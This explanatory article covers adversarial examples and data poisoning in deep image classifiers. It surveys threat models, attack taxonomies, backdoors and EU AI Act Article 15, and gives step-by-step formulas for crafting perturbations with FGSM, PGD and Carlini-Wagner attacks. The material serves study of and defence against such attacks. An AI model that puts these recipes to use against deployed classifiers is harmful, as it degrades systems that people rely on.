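# Adversarial examples and data poisoning as worst-case behaviours of deep neural networks

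## What a neural network computes and what a worst case is

A deep neural network (DNN) is a function built from layers of adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers from example data. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a trained network gives a wrong output for it. In data poisoning, someone adds or alters training examples so that the trained network misbehaves. Researchers study both as worst-case behaviours, meaning what a network does under the most damaging conditions an attacker may choose, rather than how well it does on average. Hong (2021), in *Building Secure and Reliable Deep Learning Systems from a Systems Security Perspective*, classes both this way and objects that most work on them treats the network as "an isolated mathematical concept", separate from the machine that runs it.

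### The classifier

A neural network can be trained to sort the small photographs in CIFAR-10, a public collection, into ten classes. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes the collection as 60,000 colour images, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels and shows one of ten kinds of thing, such as an airplane, a frog or a truck. A computer stores each image as a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255, with 1,024 each for red, green and blue. Researchers usually divide by 255 so that every number lies between 0 and 1. We write x for the list and y for the correct class.

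The network is a function f(x; θ) that takes x and returns ten numbers, which also depend on the network's parameters θ. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds further numbers called biases, and passes the results through a nonlinear function. The most common choice, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The weights and biases of all the layers make up θ. Even a single layer that connects each of 3,072 inputs to each of ten outputs has 30,730 parameters. Image classifiers mostly use convolutional layers, which apply the same small grid of weights at every position in the picture and so need far fewer parameters than layers that connect every input to every output.

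The last layer produces ten raw scores, called logits. The softmax function turns these into ten non-negative numbers that add up to 1, and the network predicts the class with the largest number. For a photograph of a frog, the numbers might be 0.90 for frog, 0.06 for cat and a total of 0.04 for the other eight classes. People usually read these numbers as probabilities, but softmax does not ensure that a network is right nine times out of ten when it outputs 0.90.

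### One gradient, two uses

Training needs a measure of how wrong an output is, called the loss, L. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If the correct class is "frog" and the network gives it a probability of 0.90, the loss is about 0.11. At 0.10 the loss is 2.30, and at 0.01 it is 4.61, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

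Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the aim of ordinary training as finding the θ with the smallest expected loss over the whole distribution of images and labels. Nobody can compute that expectation, because nobody has every photograph of a frog. Training settles for the mean loss over the N examples at hand:

(1/N) · [L(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + … + L(f(x_N; θ), y_N)]

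The method for reducing it is gradient descent. The gradient of the loss with respect to θ, written ∇θ L, is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. Moving every parameter a short way in the opposite direction lowers the loss. In practice the computer draws a small random batch of images, averages their gradients and makes one update:

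θ ← θ − η · (average of ∇θ L over the batch)

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. One group of Hong's CIFAR-10 networks went through the training images 50 times in batches of 32, which comes to about 78,000 updates. When the error is low enough, training stops and the developer saves θ to a file. To make a prediction, the computer loads θ into memory and evaluates f(x; θ) without changing θ.

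The loss depends on the image as well as on θ, however, and the image is still free to change. In their MIT lecture notes, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, set the two problems next to each other:

training: minimise L(f(x; θ), y) over θ

attack: maximise L(f(x + δ; θ), y) over δ

The perturbation δ is a list of 3,072 small changes, one for each number in the image. During training, the developer adjusted the parameters to lower the loss on a fixed set of images. The attacker instead leaves the parameters fixed and changes the image to raise the loss.

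Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients, can also compute ∇x L, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. It starts from the loss and works backwards through the layers. At each layer it computes the derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's weights, which training uses, and with respect to the layer's inputs, which it needs to continue to the layer before. Running the procedure one step further, past the first layer, gives ∇x L. Weights and inputs play symmetric roles in a single neuron that computes w·x + b, so the derivative with respect to the weights w is x, and the derivative with respect to the input x is w. The methods that turn ∇x L into an adversarial example differ mainly in how many steps they take and how they keep δ small.

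### Average case and worst case

Suppose the finished network classifies 9,500 of the 10,000 test images correctly. Its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that it gets right, is 95%. This is a good estimate of the chance that it will correctly classify another photograph drawn at random from the same source. But an attacker can choose the image, either by looking for one of the 500 failures or by starting from an image that the network gets right and searching its neighbourhood for one that it gets wrong. Clean accuracy doesn't measure how hard either would be. Mądry and colleagues add in the lecture notes that this should not be surprising, because training minimises an average loss that doesn't account for an adversary, so there is no reason to expect the trained network to withstand one.

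Random testing is a poor way to find rare failures, even when nobody is attacking the system. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) compares a system that fails once in a billion trials with one that never fails. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure in the first system, so the two will almost always look the same. A deliberate search for failures may distinguish them. If a capable adversary tries hard to break a system and fails, that is strong evidence that it won't fail by chance either.

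The corresponding measure changes the average loss in one place:

average-case loss: the mean over images of L(f(x; θ), y)

worst-case loss: the mean over images of the largest L(f(x + δ; θ), y) that any allowed δ can produce

Robust accuracy is also a worst-case measure. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended classifiers, defines it as the share of images that the classifier gets right under every allowed perturbation, so an image counts as wrong if even one allowed δ causes an error.

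The average is easy to estimate from a sample of a few hundred or a few thousand images. The worst case cannot be found by sampling, and each image has too many permitted variants to check them all. If an attacker may move each of the 3,072 colour values up or down by at most 8 of its 255 steps, each value has up to 17 settings, and one photograph has as many as 10³⁷⁸⁰ permitted variants. Cleverer search does not remove the difficulty, since computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for very shallow networks, as Croce and colleagues note. Researchers instead run the best attacks they have and count the images that survive. This gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because another attack might succeed where these failed, and a weak attack makes a network look better than it is. A certificate, which is a proof that no allowed perturbation can change a given prediction,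 gives a lower bound, often well below the true value.

The worst-case loss takes the maximum over perturbations of each image, but it still averages the results over images. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) objects that a robust accuracy of 90% doesn't show which images are easiest to attack, or how small a perturbation is enough. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raise the same objection about poisoning in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* Poisoning researchers usually pick target images at random and report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted, which averages over easy and hard targets. A defender would want to know about the easiest targets, while anyone judging the power of an attack should look at the hardest. A worst-case claim therefore needs to specify what the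 worst is taken over and for whom it is bad.

Averages are still the right measure for some questions. Croce and colleagues also rank networks on naturally occurring types of image corruption, using a plain mean because no attacker chooses the corruption.

### Where the attacks fall in a model's life

Developing and using a model involves collecting data, training the model, storing it and making predictions with it. The US standards agency NIST (2025) divides this process into a training stage and a deployment stage in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It places data poisoning in the training stage and adversarial examples, which it calls evasion, in the deployment stage.

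A poisoner acts during data collection and may never touch the model. The damage occurs during ordinary training, when gradient descent fits the bad examples along with the good ones. Xu and colleagues point out that a poisoner who wants the network to misclassify a particular photograph cannot edit that photograph and has to change θ through the training set, whereas the maker of an adversarial example edits the photograph and leaves θ unchanged. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a behaviour during training and later activates it by adding a chosen pattern, the trigger, to an input. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data.

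Chen and Liu (2022), in *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, describe the model between training and prediction as frozen, though developers may still compress it or store its parameters with fewer digits before they release it. The parameters are then stored in a file and later loaded into a computer's memory, where an attacker with the right access could change them directly. NIST classifies control of the parameters as model poisoning, which it separates from data poisoning. Hong observes that earlier studies of altered parameters measured a network's average performance as changes accumulated, while an adversary seeks the worst case, the greatest damage from the smallest change.

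Chen and Liu note that the owners of a deployed model may update it by training it again on new data, which gives a poisoner another chance to attack.

### The threat model

A worst case can be defined only relative to limits on the attacker. Without limits, an attacker could replace the photograph of the frog with one of a truck, and "truck" would then be the correct answer. A threat model sets these limits by specifying what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence itself, arguing that without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false.

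Some attackers will accept any wrong label, while others need a particular one. In malware detection, an attacker may only care about getting malware classified as benign. A poisoner may want to lower accuracy in general (indiscriminate poisoning) or to change the predictions on chosen inputs without affecting the rest (targeted poisoning).

A white-box attacker has the architecture and the parameters, and can therefore compute ∇x L directly. A black-box attacker has neither, but may be able to submit images and see the ten probabilities, or perhaps only the winning label. The attacker may also build an adversarial example on a different network and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. NIST uses "gray-box" for the cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters. The white-box assumption deliberately favours the attacker.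 Carlini and colleagues justify it by Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A network that withstands white-box attackers also withstands black-box ones, but the reverse does not hold.

"White-box" has to mean something slightly different for poisoning, because the final parameters do not exist when the attacker acts. Xu and colleagues call their attacker white-box because it knows the clean training data, the architecture and the training procedure.

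That leaves what the attacker can change. For adversarial examples the limit is the perturbation budget ε, the largest change to an input that the threat model allows, and it depends on how one measures change. Two measures dominate:

L-infinity: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest single |δᵢ|

L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ₃₀₇₂²)

An L-infinity budget caps how far any one colour value may move, however many of them move. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, so an L2 budget allows a large change to a few values or a tiny change to all of them. For CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues use budgets of 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. Moving one value by 0.5, half the range from dark to bright, stays within the L2 budget but exceeds the L-infinity budget nearly sixteenfold.

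Researchers choose such numbers so that the true class stays the same. An image of a frog changed by 8/255 should still look like a frog to a person. Carlini and colleagues concede that these budgets are a poor match for real threats, since the author of a malicious program doesn't care how many bytes change as long as the program still works. They argue, however, that a network that fails against small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. The test is therefore much more useful for exposing weak networks than for declaring a network safe.

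For poisoning, the main limit is the poison rate ρ, the share of the training data that the attacker controls. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) defines ρ as the fraction of training examples that the attacker replaces. Xu and colleagues, who write the poison rate as ε, give 1% as a typical value, which is 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues use ρ for the worst-case loss instead. The poison rate limits how many images the attacker can change, and it can be combined with a perturbation budget that limits how much each image changes. For example, the attacker whom Xu and colleagues assume must leave the labels alone and may alter each poisoned image only imperceptibly.

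## How researchers have classified attacks on learning systems

A taxonomy sorts attackers into kinds, unlike a threat model, which describes a single attacker. In 2006, when spam filters were a typical target, security researchers drew up an influential taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that covered both data poisoning and what people now call adversarial examples. Later taxonomies added the attacker's knowledge, the path that data takes through a system, and privacy. Most of them did not cover attacks on the computer itself. This history is relevant to a complaint that several researchers have made since 2019, that the field studied its attacks in isolation.

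### Three axes and a spam filter

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, had in mind spam filters and intrusion detection systems, which are programs that watch network traffic for signs of a break-in. They sorted attacks along three axes:

- **Influence.** A causative attack alters training through control over the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and looks for weaknesses in the finished system, for example by probing it. Data poisoning is causative, and an adversarial example is exploratory.
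- **Kind of harm.** An integrity attack gets hostile input accepted as harmless. An availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable.
- **Specificity.** A targeted attack concerns one input or a few, and an indiscriminate attack concerns a broad class, such as any spam at all. This axis is a spectrum.

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), published by the same group four years later, analyses a spam filter that learns from the words in messages. The table is based on its examples.

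| Influence and harm | What the attacker does | Targeted version | Indiscriminate version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causative, integrity | Sends innocent messages containing the words of a future spam, so that the filter learns to accept them | One particular spam gets through | Any one of several variants gets through |
| Causative, availability | Sends spam padded with ordinary words, so that the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam | The filter blocks one chosen message | The filter blocks much legitimate mail |
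| Exploratory, integrity | Rewords or disguises spam until the filter accepts it | A chosen spam gets through | Whichever spam works gets through |
| Exploratory, availability | Sends spam with the victim's address as the sender, so that bounces and angry replies flood the victim's inbox | One person's inbox fills up | Any of several inboxes fill up |

In the causative integrity attack, a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" might first send "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The messages differ in meaning, but a filter that looks only at which words occur cannot tell them apart. The attack works only if the filter retrains on the harmless message before the spam campaign starts.

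The last row fits less well because the filter makes no mistake there. The replies that flood the inbox really are not spam. Barreno and colleagues found few attacks of this kind on the learning component of a system, and suspected that there are easier ways to shut down a service without touching its training. They did imagine one such attack, on filters that analyse attached images. This takes much longer than reading text, so an attacker could delay the mail by sending many images.

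The 2010 paper also describes the attacks as games. The defender first chooses a learning procedure. In the exploratory game, the attacker then chooses how to generate the data that the trained classifier will face. In the causative game, the attacker also chooses how to generate the training data, so a poisoner can act at both stages. Newsome and colleagues had already used both stages in 2006 in their "red herring" attack on a program that learns to recognise computer viruses. The attacker puts a meaningless feature into every malicious sample that the defender collects, so the program learns that a virus must have that feature. The attacker then leaves the feature out of the real virus, which goes undetected.

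Learning methods usually assume that the data a system receives in use come from the same distribution as its training data. In this account, poisoning and evasion both break that assumption, either by changing the training data or by changing the input to create an adversarial example. Barreno and colleagues see the central problem of secure learning as how to respond when the assumption has failed.

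The categories can also support exact questions about worst cases. The 2006 paper analyses a causative, targeted integrity attack on a very simple detector, which draws a sphere of fixed radius around the mean of its training data and flags anything outside. The detector regularly retrains on whatever it has accepted. An attacker can therefore place new points just at the edge of the sphere and drag its centre, round by round, towards an input that the detector would have flagged. If the detector starts with N training points and the attacker has to move the centre by D radii, the number of attack points M must satisfy

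M ≥ N · (e^D − 1)

With 1,000 initial points, an attacker needs at least about 1,700 attack points to move the centre by one radius, 6,400 to move it by two, and 19,100 to move it by three. This bound holds even if the attacker knows everything about the detector and supplies all of its new data.

The three axes do not distinguish attackers by what they know, because Barreno and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm. The axes also omit attackers who reach the learned parameters through the computer that stores them, since the influence axis covers only control over training data. The 2006 paper reserves the word "attack" for attacks on the learner and calls an attack on a computer system an "intrusion".

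### Goal, knowledge and capability

Biggio and Roli (2018), in *Wild Patterns*, extend these axes into a description of the attacker under three headings: goal, knowledge and capability.

They keep integrity and availability as attacker goals and add privacy, which an attacker violates by extracting information about the system, its users or its data. They also separate the choice of which inputs to attack from the choice of which wrong label those inputs should receive, because the word "targeted" is often used without distinguishing the two. Someone who wants one photograph of a frog to receive any label except "frog" is targeting a specific input but not a specific label. Some papers on deep networks use "targeted" only for the choice of label, which makes their results easy to confuse with results on targeted poisoning.

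An attacker may know up to four things about a learning system: its training data, the features it uses, its learning algorithm and its trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows all four. A gray-box attacker typically knows the features and the kind of algorithm, collects similar data, and trains a substitute model to prepare the attack. Biggio and Roli doubt the claim, made in some papers on black-box attacks, that an attacker can know nothing about the system. Anyone who attacks an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and, if it sorts animals, that it was trained on pictures of animals. Such knowledge can determine whether an attack works. For example, adding code that never runs to a malicious program won't fool a detector based on what programs do when they run.

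Capability covers which data the attacker can change and what the changes must preserve. Once the three headings are specified, the attack becomes an optimisation problem: the attacker searches the permitted changes for those that best serve the goal. The same formulation covers changes to training data and changes to inputs. It also lets researchers compare defences by plotting a classifier's accuracy as the attack gets stronger. A classifier that is more accurate than another without an attack may be less accurate under a strong one.

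Biggio and Roli also describe a division among researchers. Work on evading learned classifiers began in computer security, where Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, and Lowd and Meek soon after, showed that a few changes to a spam message could get it past a linear filter while leaving it readable. A second wave began in 2014, after Szegedy and colleagues showed that imperceptible changes to an image could fool a deep network. Many researchers in the second wave treated 2014 as the start of the field and, according to Biggio and Roli, rediscovered phenomena that the security researchers already knew. The division was therefore between older work on simpler classifiers and newer work on deep networks, rather than between evasion and poisoning, since the security researchers had studied both.

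### From the learner to the data pipeline

Two years earlier, in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) had found a similar problem on a wider scale. Work on the security of machine learning was scattered across machine learning, security, statistics and the theory of computation, and there had been few attempts at a common vocabulary. Papernot and colleagues proposed a threat model for the whole data pipeline, to replace models that considered "ML algorithms in isolation".

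In their pipeline, a system collects data from sensors or files, converts it to digital form, runs the model, and passes the output to something that acts on it. In a self-driving car, the camera records a scene, software turns it into pixels, the network outputs "stop sign", and the car brakes. An attacker can interfere with data collection or processing, corrupt the model, or tamper with its output. Someone who changes "stop sign" to "speed limit" on its way to the brakes needs neither an adversarial example nor poisoned data, so a taxonomy that covers only attacks on the learner would miss this attack.

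This did broaden the classification, but the pipeline describes the flow of data rather than the computation. Every step also depends on processors and memory, which an attacker might disturb or observe. Papernot and colleagues say they lack the space to cover trusted computing platforms, which are hardware and software that protect a computation even when an attacker controls other parts of the machine.

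The taxonomy that Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote for NIST, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, combines much of this earlier work. It separates predictive systems, such as image classifiers, from generative ones, such as chatbots. Within each group it sorts attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive systems it lists six capabilities:

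- control over part of the training data;
- control over the model's parameters;
- control over the inputs at test time;
- a limit on control over the training labels, which separates poisoners who can mislabel examples from those who cannot;
- control over source code, including outside libraries and random number generators;
- access to the model through queries.

Listing attackers' capabilities separately shows that one kind of damage can have several causes. For example, an attacker can plant a backdoor through the training data, or through the source code, especially if the developer outsources training. The list also covers attacks that were only hypothetical when Barreno and colleagues wrote. One is the energy-latency attack, in which someone who can only send queries makes the model use more time or energy. Vassilev and colleagues class this as an availability attack.

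Vassilev and colleagues also note that many AI systems are open both to attacks on machine learning and to conventional attacks on the platforms that run them, and they leave the latter to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. This splits an attack that changes a stored parameter through a fault in the computer's memory, because its effect is classed as control over the model while its method is classed as an attack on the platform. Some such limit is understandable, given that they count more than 11,000 works on adversarial machine learning posted to one preprint server between 2021 and July 2024, but it leaves the connection between the method and its effect for others to study.

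### The wording of the EU AI Act

Both attacks now appear by name in European law. The AI Act sets requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, and Article 15 deals with their accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 5 requires these systems to withstand "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" through weaknesses in the system. Where appropriate, the technical solutions must include measures "to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" the following:

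- "attacks trying to manipulate the training data set (data poisoning)";
- "model poisoning", meaning similar attacks on ready-trained components that developers use to train a new model;
- "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the Act also calls "adversarial examples or model evasion";
- "confidentiality attacks";
- "model flaws".

The list resembles the research taxonomies and does not mention hardware. The opening requirement is broader, however, and seems to cover an attack through the computer's memory.

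Paragraph 4 deals separately with errors, faults and inconsistencies. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes a parallel distinction in the technical literature between adversarial and non-adversarial causes of unexpected outputs. Either kind can affect the model, its inputs or its training data, so the same damage could raise different legal questions depending on its cause. For example, a changed parameter looks like a matter for paragraph 4 if a failing memory chip caused the change, but for paragraph 5 if an attacker did.

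Paragraph 5 of Article 15 requires solutions appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, but it specifies no perturbation budget, poison rate or minimum robust accuracy. Another part of the article requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness.

None of these requirements applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under the amended *Article 113*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as certain biometric systems, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they belong to products under EU product legislation. The amendment also allows the Commission to limit requirements such as those of Article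 15 for some of these products, where the product legislation already gives equal or better protection.

### Two charges of isolation

In *A Tale of Evil Twins*, Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019) wrote that researchers had studied adversarial inputs and poisoned models intensively but "in parallel", with little understanding of the connections between them. They asked what a network's weakness to one attack implies about its weakness to the other, and whether using both together makes each more effective. To find out, they built an attack that adjusts the input and the model jointly. Their "poisoned models" include both networks trained on poisoned data and networks whose parameters someone has altered directly.

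The taxonomies had already treated adversarial examples and data poisoning together. Barreno and colleagues had put both attacks in one scheme thirteen years earlier, and their causative attacker could act on both training data and later inputs. Biggio and Roli had described both attacks with one optimisation problem. Pang and colleagues also acknowledge that backdoor attacks already changed the model and the input together, but criticise them for fixing parts of the design by hand, such as the shape of the trigger, instead of optimising the two together.

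Pang and colleagues had good reason to say that nobody had systematically measured how adversarial examples and data poisoning interact in deep networks, although the idea of a combined attack was old by 2019. Putting two attacks in the same table does not show how they affect each other. Barreno and colleagues treated their axes as independent, which gave at least eight classes of attack, and a researcher could work on one class for years without considering the others.

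Hong made a different criticism in 2021, that researchers treated deep learning as "an isolated mathematical concept". Deep learning systems depend on hardware, system software, communication networks and the people who operate them, and an attacker may target any of these. In Hong's account, machine learning researchers believed that networks tolerate small changes to their parameters, and some systems researchers had concluded that random memory errors make a poor attack. These beliefs reinforced each other and created a false sense of security. Hong tested the systems' security with attacks on memory, on the secrecy of a network's design and on its running time.

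Hong was not the first to ask for a wider view. In 2016, five years earlier, Papernot and colleagues had criticised the study of algorithms "in isolation", and Papernot later sat on Hong's dissertation committee. The phrase is also too sweeping if taken literally, because security researchers had long considered systems in use, including malware that had to keep working and filters that had to retrain. But Papernot and colleagues' wider view covered the flow of data and left out trusted computing platforms. Hong's criticism was fair on hardware, and it still applied to NIST's taxonomy in 2025. His own account suggests a more exact criticism, that systems researchers had studied memory faults and machine learning researchers had studied parameter changes, but the two groups had seldom combined their results.

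In *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, Wang and Luan (2026) again object that researchers examine threats in isolation, and propose to classify attacks by how they pass between data and models. For example, poisoning goes from data to model, and recovering training examples from a model's outputs goes from model to data. This makes some interactions easier to see, such as the finding that poisoning a model can make it easier to tell whether a particular record was in its training data. However, Wang and Luan give little attention to classical adversarial examples, one of the two attacks that Pang and colleagues wanted to bring together, because other surveys cover them well.

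### Three senses of isolation

These complaints use the same word for different problems. Pang and colleagues meant that researchers isolate adversarial examples and poisoning *from each other* when they study one attack, or a defence against it, without checking what happens to the other. An experiment that applies both attacks to the same network can test whether this omission matters.

Hong's main criticism is that researchers isolate a network *from the machine*, meaning that they treat f(x; θ) as a formula and ignore the computer that evaluates it. The formula does not specify how long the calculation takes, how the computer stores each parameter, or who else can use the same memory. Testing this criticism requires attacks on networks running on actual hardware.

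An attack can also be isolated *from real attackers' aims*, if the threat model gives the attacker a goal that few people have or a restriction that real attackers can ignore. Hong observes that most work tries to change predictions, although an attacker might prefer to slow a system down or steal its design. Carlini and colleagues made a related concession about perturbation budgets. Biggio and Roli give an example from the history of spam. In 2005, spammers began putting their messages inside images, where filters that read text could not find them. Defenders responded with software that extracts text from images, and spammers then added random noise to confuse it. A threat model that allowed the attacker only to add or change words would have excluded both tactics. Laboratory experiments alone cannot settle this third question, which also requires evidence of what attackers do.

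Progress on one kind of isolation does not necessarily help with the others. Barreno and colleagues considered both poisoning and adversarial examples and based their examples on spammers' goals, but left out the hardware. Pang and colleagues combined the two attacks, but their method optimises the input and the parameters without considering where they are stored. Hong included the hardware, but flipping a bit in memory requires no poisoned training data, so those experiments cannot show how the two attacks interact.

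## How adversarial examples are made

To turn an image x of class y into an adversarial example, an attacker usually tries to solve this problem:

maximise L(f(x + δ; θ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

The second condition keeps the result a valid image. The loss rises and falls in complicated ways as the image changes, so no practical method is guaranteed to find the maximum for a large network. Attackers instead search for a change that is good enough.

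### Two independent discoveries

Two groups arrived at this kind of search in 2013 from different starting points. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first appeared in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues studied whether attackers could get malware past a detector that learns from examples. Their detectors classified PDF files by how often each of about 100 keywords occurred. Removing content can corrupt a PDF, but adding content is easy, so the attacker could only increase the counts, up to a fixed total. The attacker followed the gradient of the detector's score towards "legitimate". Adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear detector.

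In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues wanted to interpret what deep networks learn, according to Biggio and Roli, so they looked for the smallest change to an image that would change the label the network gave it. They expected to see changes to the object or its background, but the changes were almost invisible.

Szegedy and colleagues therefore posed the problem the other way round. They fixed the wrong label t and minimised the size of the change. This is hard to solve directly, so, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains, they minimised a sum instead:

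c · ‖δ‖² + L(f(x + δ; θ), t)

A large c favours small changes, which may not produce the label t. Lowering c favours changes that do produce t, but they may be larger than necessary. Trying different values of c leads to a small change that still produces t.

Biggio and Roli say this second formulation led to a common misconception that an adversarial example has to change the input as little as possible. Finding the smallest change is a sensible way to measure a network's sensitivity, but an attacker has little reason to stop at the first error. Biggio and colleagues had pointed out that if a file barely crosses the decision boundary, a defender can catch it by adjusting the threshold slightly. Their attacker instead used the whole budget to make the detector as confident as possible in the wrong answer.

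### A linear example

A classifier with a single linear score shows how small changes can have a large effect. Suppose it computes w·x + b from the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image and answers "frog" if the score is positive. Every weight has size 0.05, some positive and some negative, and the budget is 8/255 in L-infinity. The attacker lowers each value that has a positive weight and raises each value that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score by only about 0.0016, but they all push in the same direction:

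3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255 ≈ 4.8

An image with a score of 4 would now have a score of −0.8, and the classifier would no longer answer "frog".

Random noise of the same size has far less effect. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down, most of the changes cancel out. The typical size of a sum of n random steps grows with √n rather than n, so the score typically moves by

√3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255 ≈ 0.09

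The worst case is therefore n/√n = √n times as large as the typical case, or about 55 times here. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 colour values, the ratio would be about 388. Random noise could match the worst case only if all 3,072 coin tosses came out right, which has a probability of about one in 10⁹²⁵.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the general form of this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If a model has n inputs and its weights have average size m, changing each input by at most ε can move the score by as much as εmn, which grows with the number of inputs. They also trained a network on images with random noise of size ε. It still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial images, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. They concluded that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear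 functions. This is one of several competing explanations.

### One step: the gradient-sign method

A deep network has no single list of weights that tells the attacker which way to move each value. But the gradient ∇x L can take their place, because close to x the loss is approximately linear:

L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ≈ L(f(x; θ), y) + δ·∇x L

Under an L-infinity budget, the last term is largest when every δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as the matching entry of the gradient. This gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

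x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇x L(f(x; θ), y))

The attacker runs the network on the image, computes the loss and backpropagates to get the gradient with respect to the colour values. The attacker then moves each value by ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient and clips the result to the range 0 to 1. The attack needs one run of backpropagation. Under an L2 budget, the best step is instead ε · ∇x L / ‖∇x L‖₂, which moves some values much more than others.

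For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the exact worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. This ε lets each pixel change by a quarter of the range from black to white, but people can still read the digits easily because nearly every pixel is either ink or blank paper. At the same ε, a deeper network that classified all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

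FGSM's weakness is that its linear approximation holds only near x, while its step goes straight to the edge of the budget. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) tested FGSM on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. FGSM roughly halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest budget, 2/255, but larger budgets up to 32/255 lowered it little further.

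### Many steps: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and computes a new gradient after each one. In the version that Mądry and colleagues made standard, the attack starts at a random point within the budget:

x⁰ = x + a random change of at most ε to each value

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇x L(f(xᵗ; θ), y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. For example, with a budget of 8, a colour value of 100 on the scale from 0 to 255 may range from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 105 and its entry in the gradient is positive, a first step of size 2 raises it to 107. If the entry is still positive, the second step takes it to 109 and the projection returns it to 108. The other 3,071 values have also changed, so the entry may now turn negative. The third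 step would then lower the value to 106, a correction FGSM cannot make because it takes only one step.

To make a particular label t more likely, an attacker uses the loss for t and subtracts the step instead of adding it. Kurakin and colleagues chose the label to which the network assigned the lowest probability, because on ImageNet an attack that accepts any error may only change one breed of sled dog into another.

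Kurakin and colleagues had already used the same steps as PGD without the random start, and Biggio and Roli note that attacks with projected gradients go back to the 2013 work on PDF files.

The extra steps make the attack considerably stronger. Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 to attack a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist such attacks. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Testing it only with FGSM would have overestimated its robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

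PGD finds a local maximum of the loss, but a much higher one might exist elsewhere within the budget. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on several images, using 100,000 random starting points for each. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but the final losses for any one image were almost the same. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher maxima, though they acknowledged that isolated ones might exist. Restarts can still help a little. On their handwritten-digit network, 100 steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 91.8% with one random start and 89.3% with 20, counting an image as wrong if any run succeeded.

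### The smallest change, and one change for many images

Carlini and Wagner returned to the question of the smallest change in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), with attacks for three measures of distance: L2, L-infinity and the number of inputs changed. In the general form that Chen and Liu give, the attack minimises

‖δ‖ + λ · max( z_y − z_k + κ, 0 )

where z_y is the logit of the correct class and z_k is the largest of the other logits. If "frog" has a logit of 5 and "cat" has 3, and κ is 0, the second term is 2λ. It falls to zero once "cat" catches up with "frog", and from then on the attack only has to shrink δ. A positive κ demands a more confident error. The attacker tries different values of λ to find the smallest one that works, and rewrites the problem in a new variable so that every solution is a valid image.

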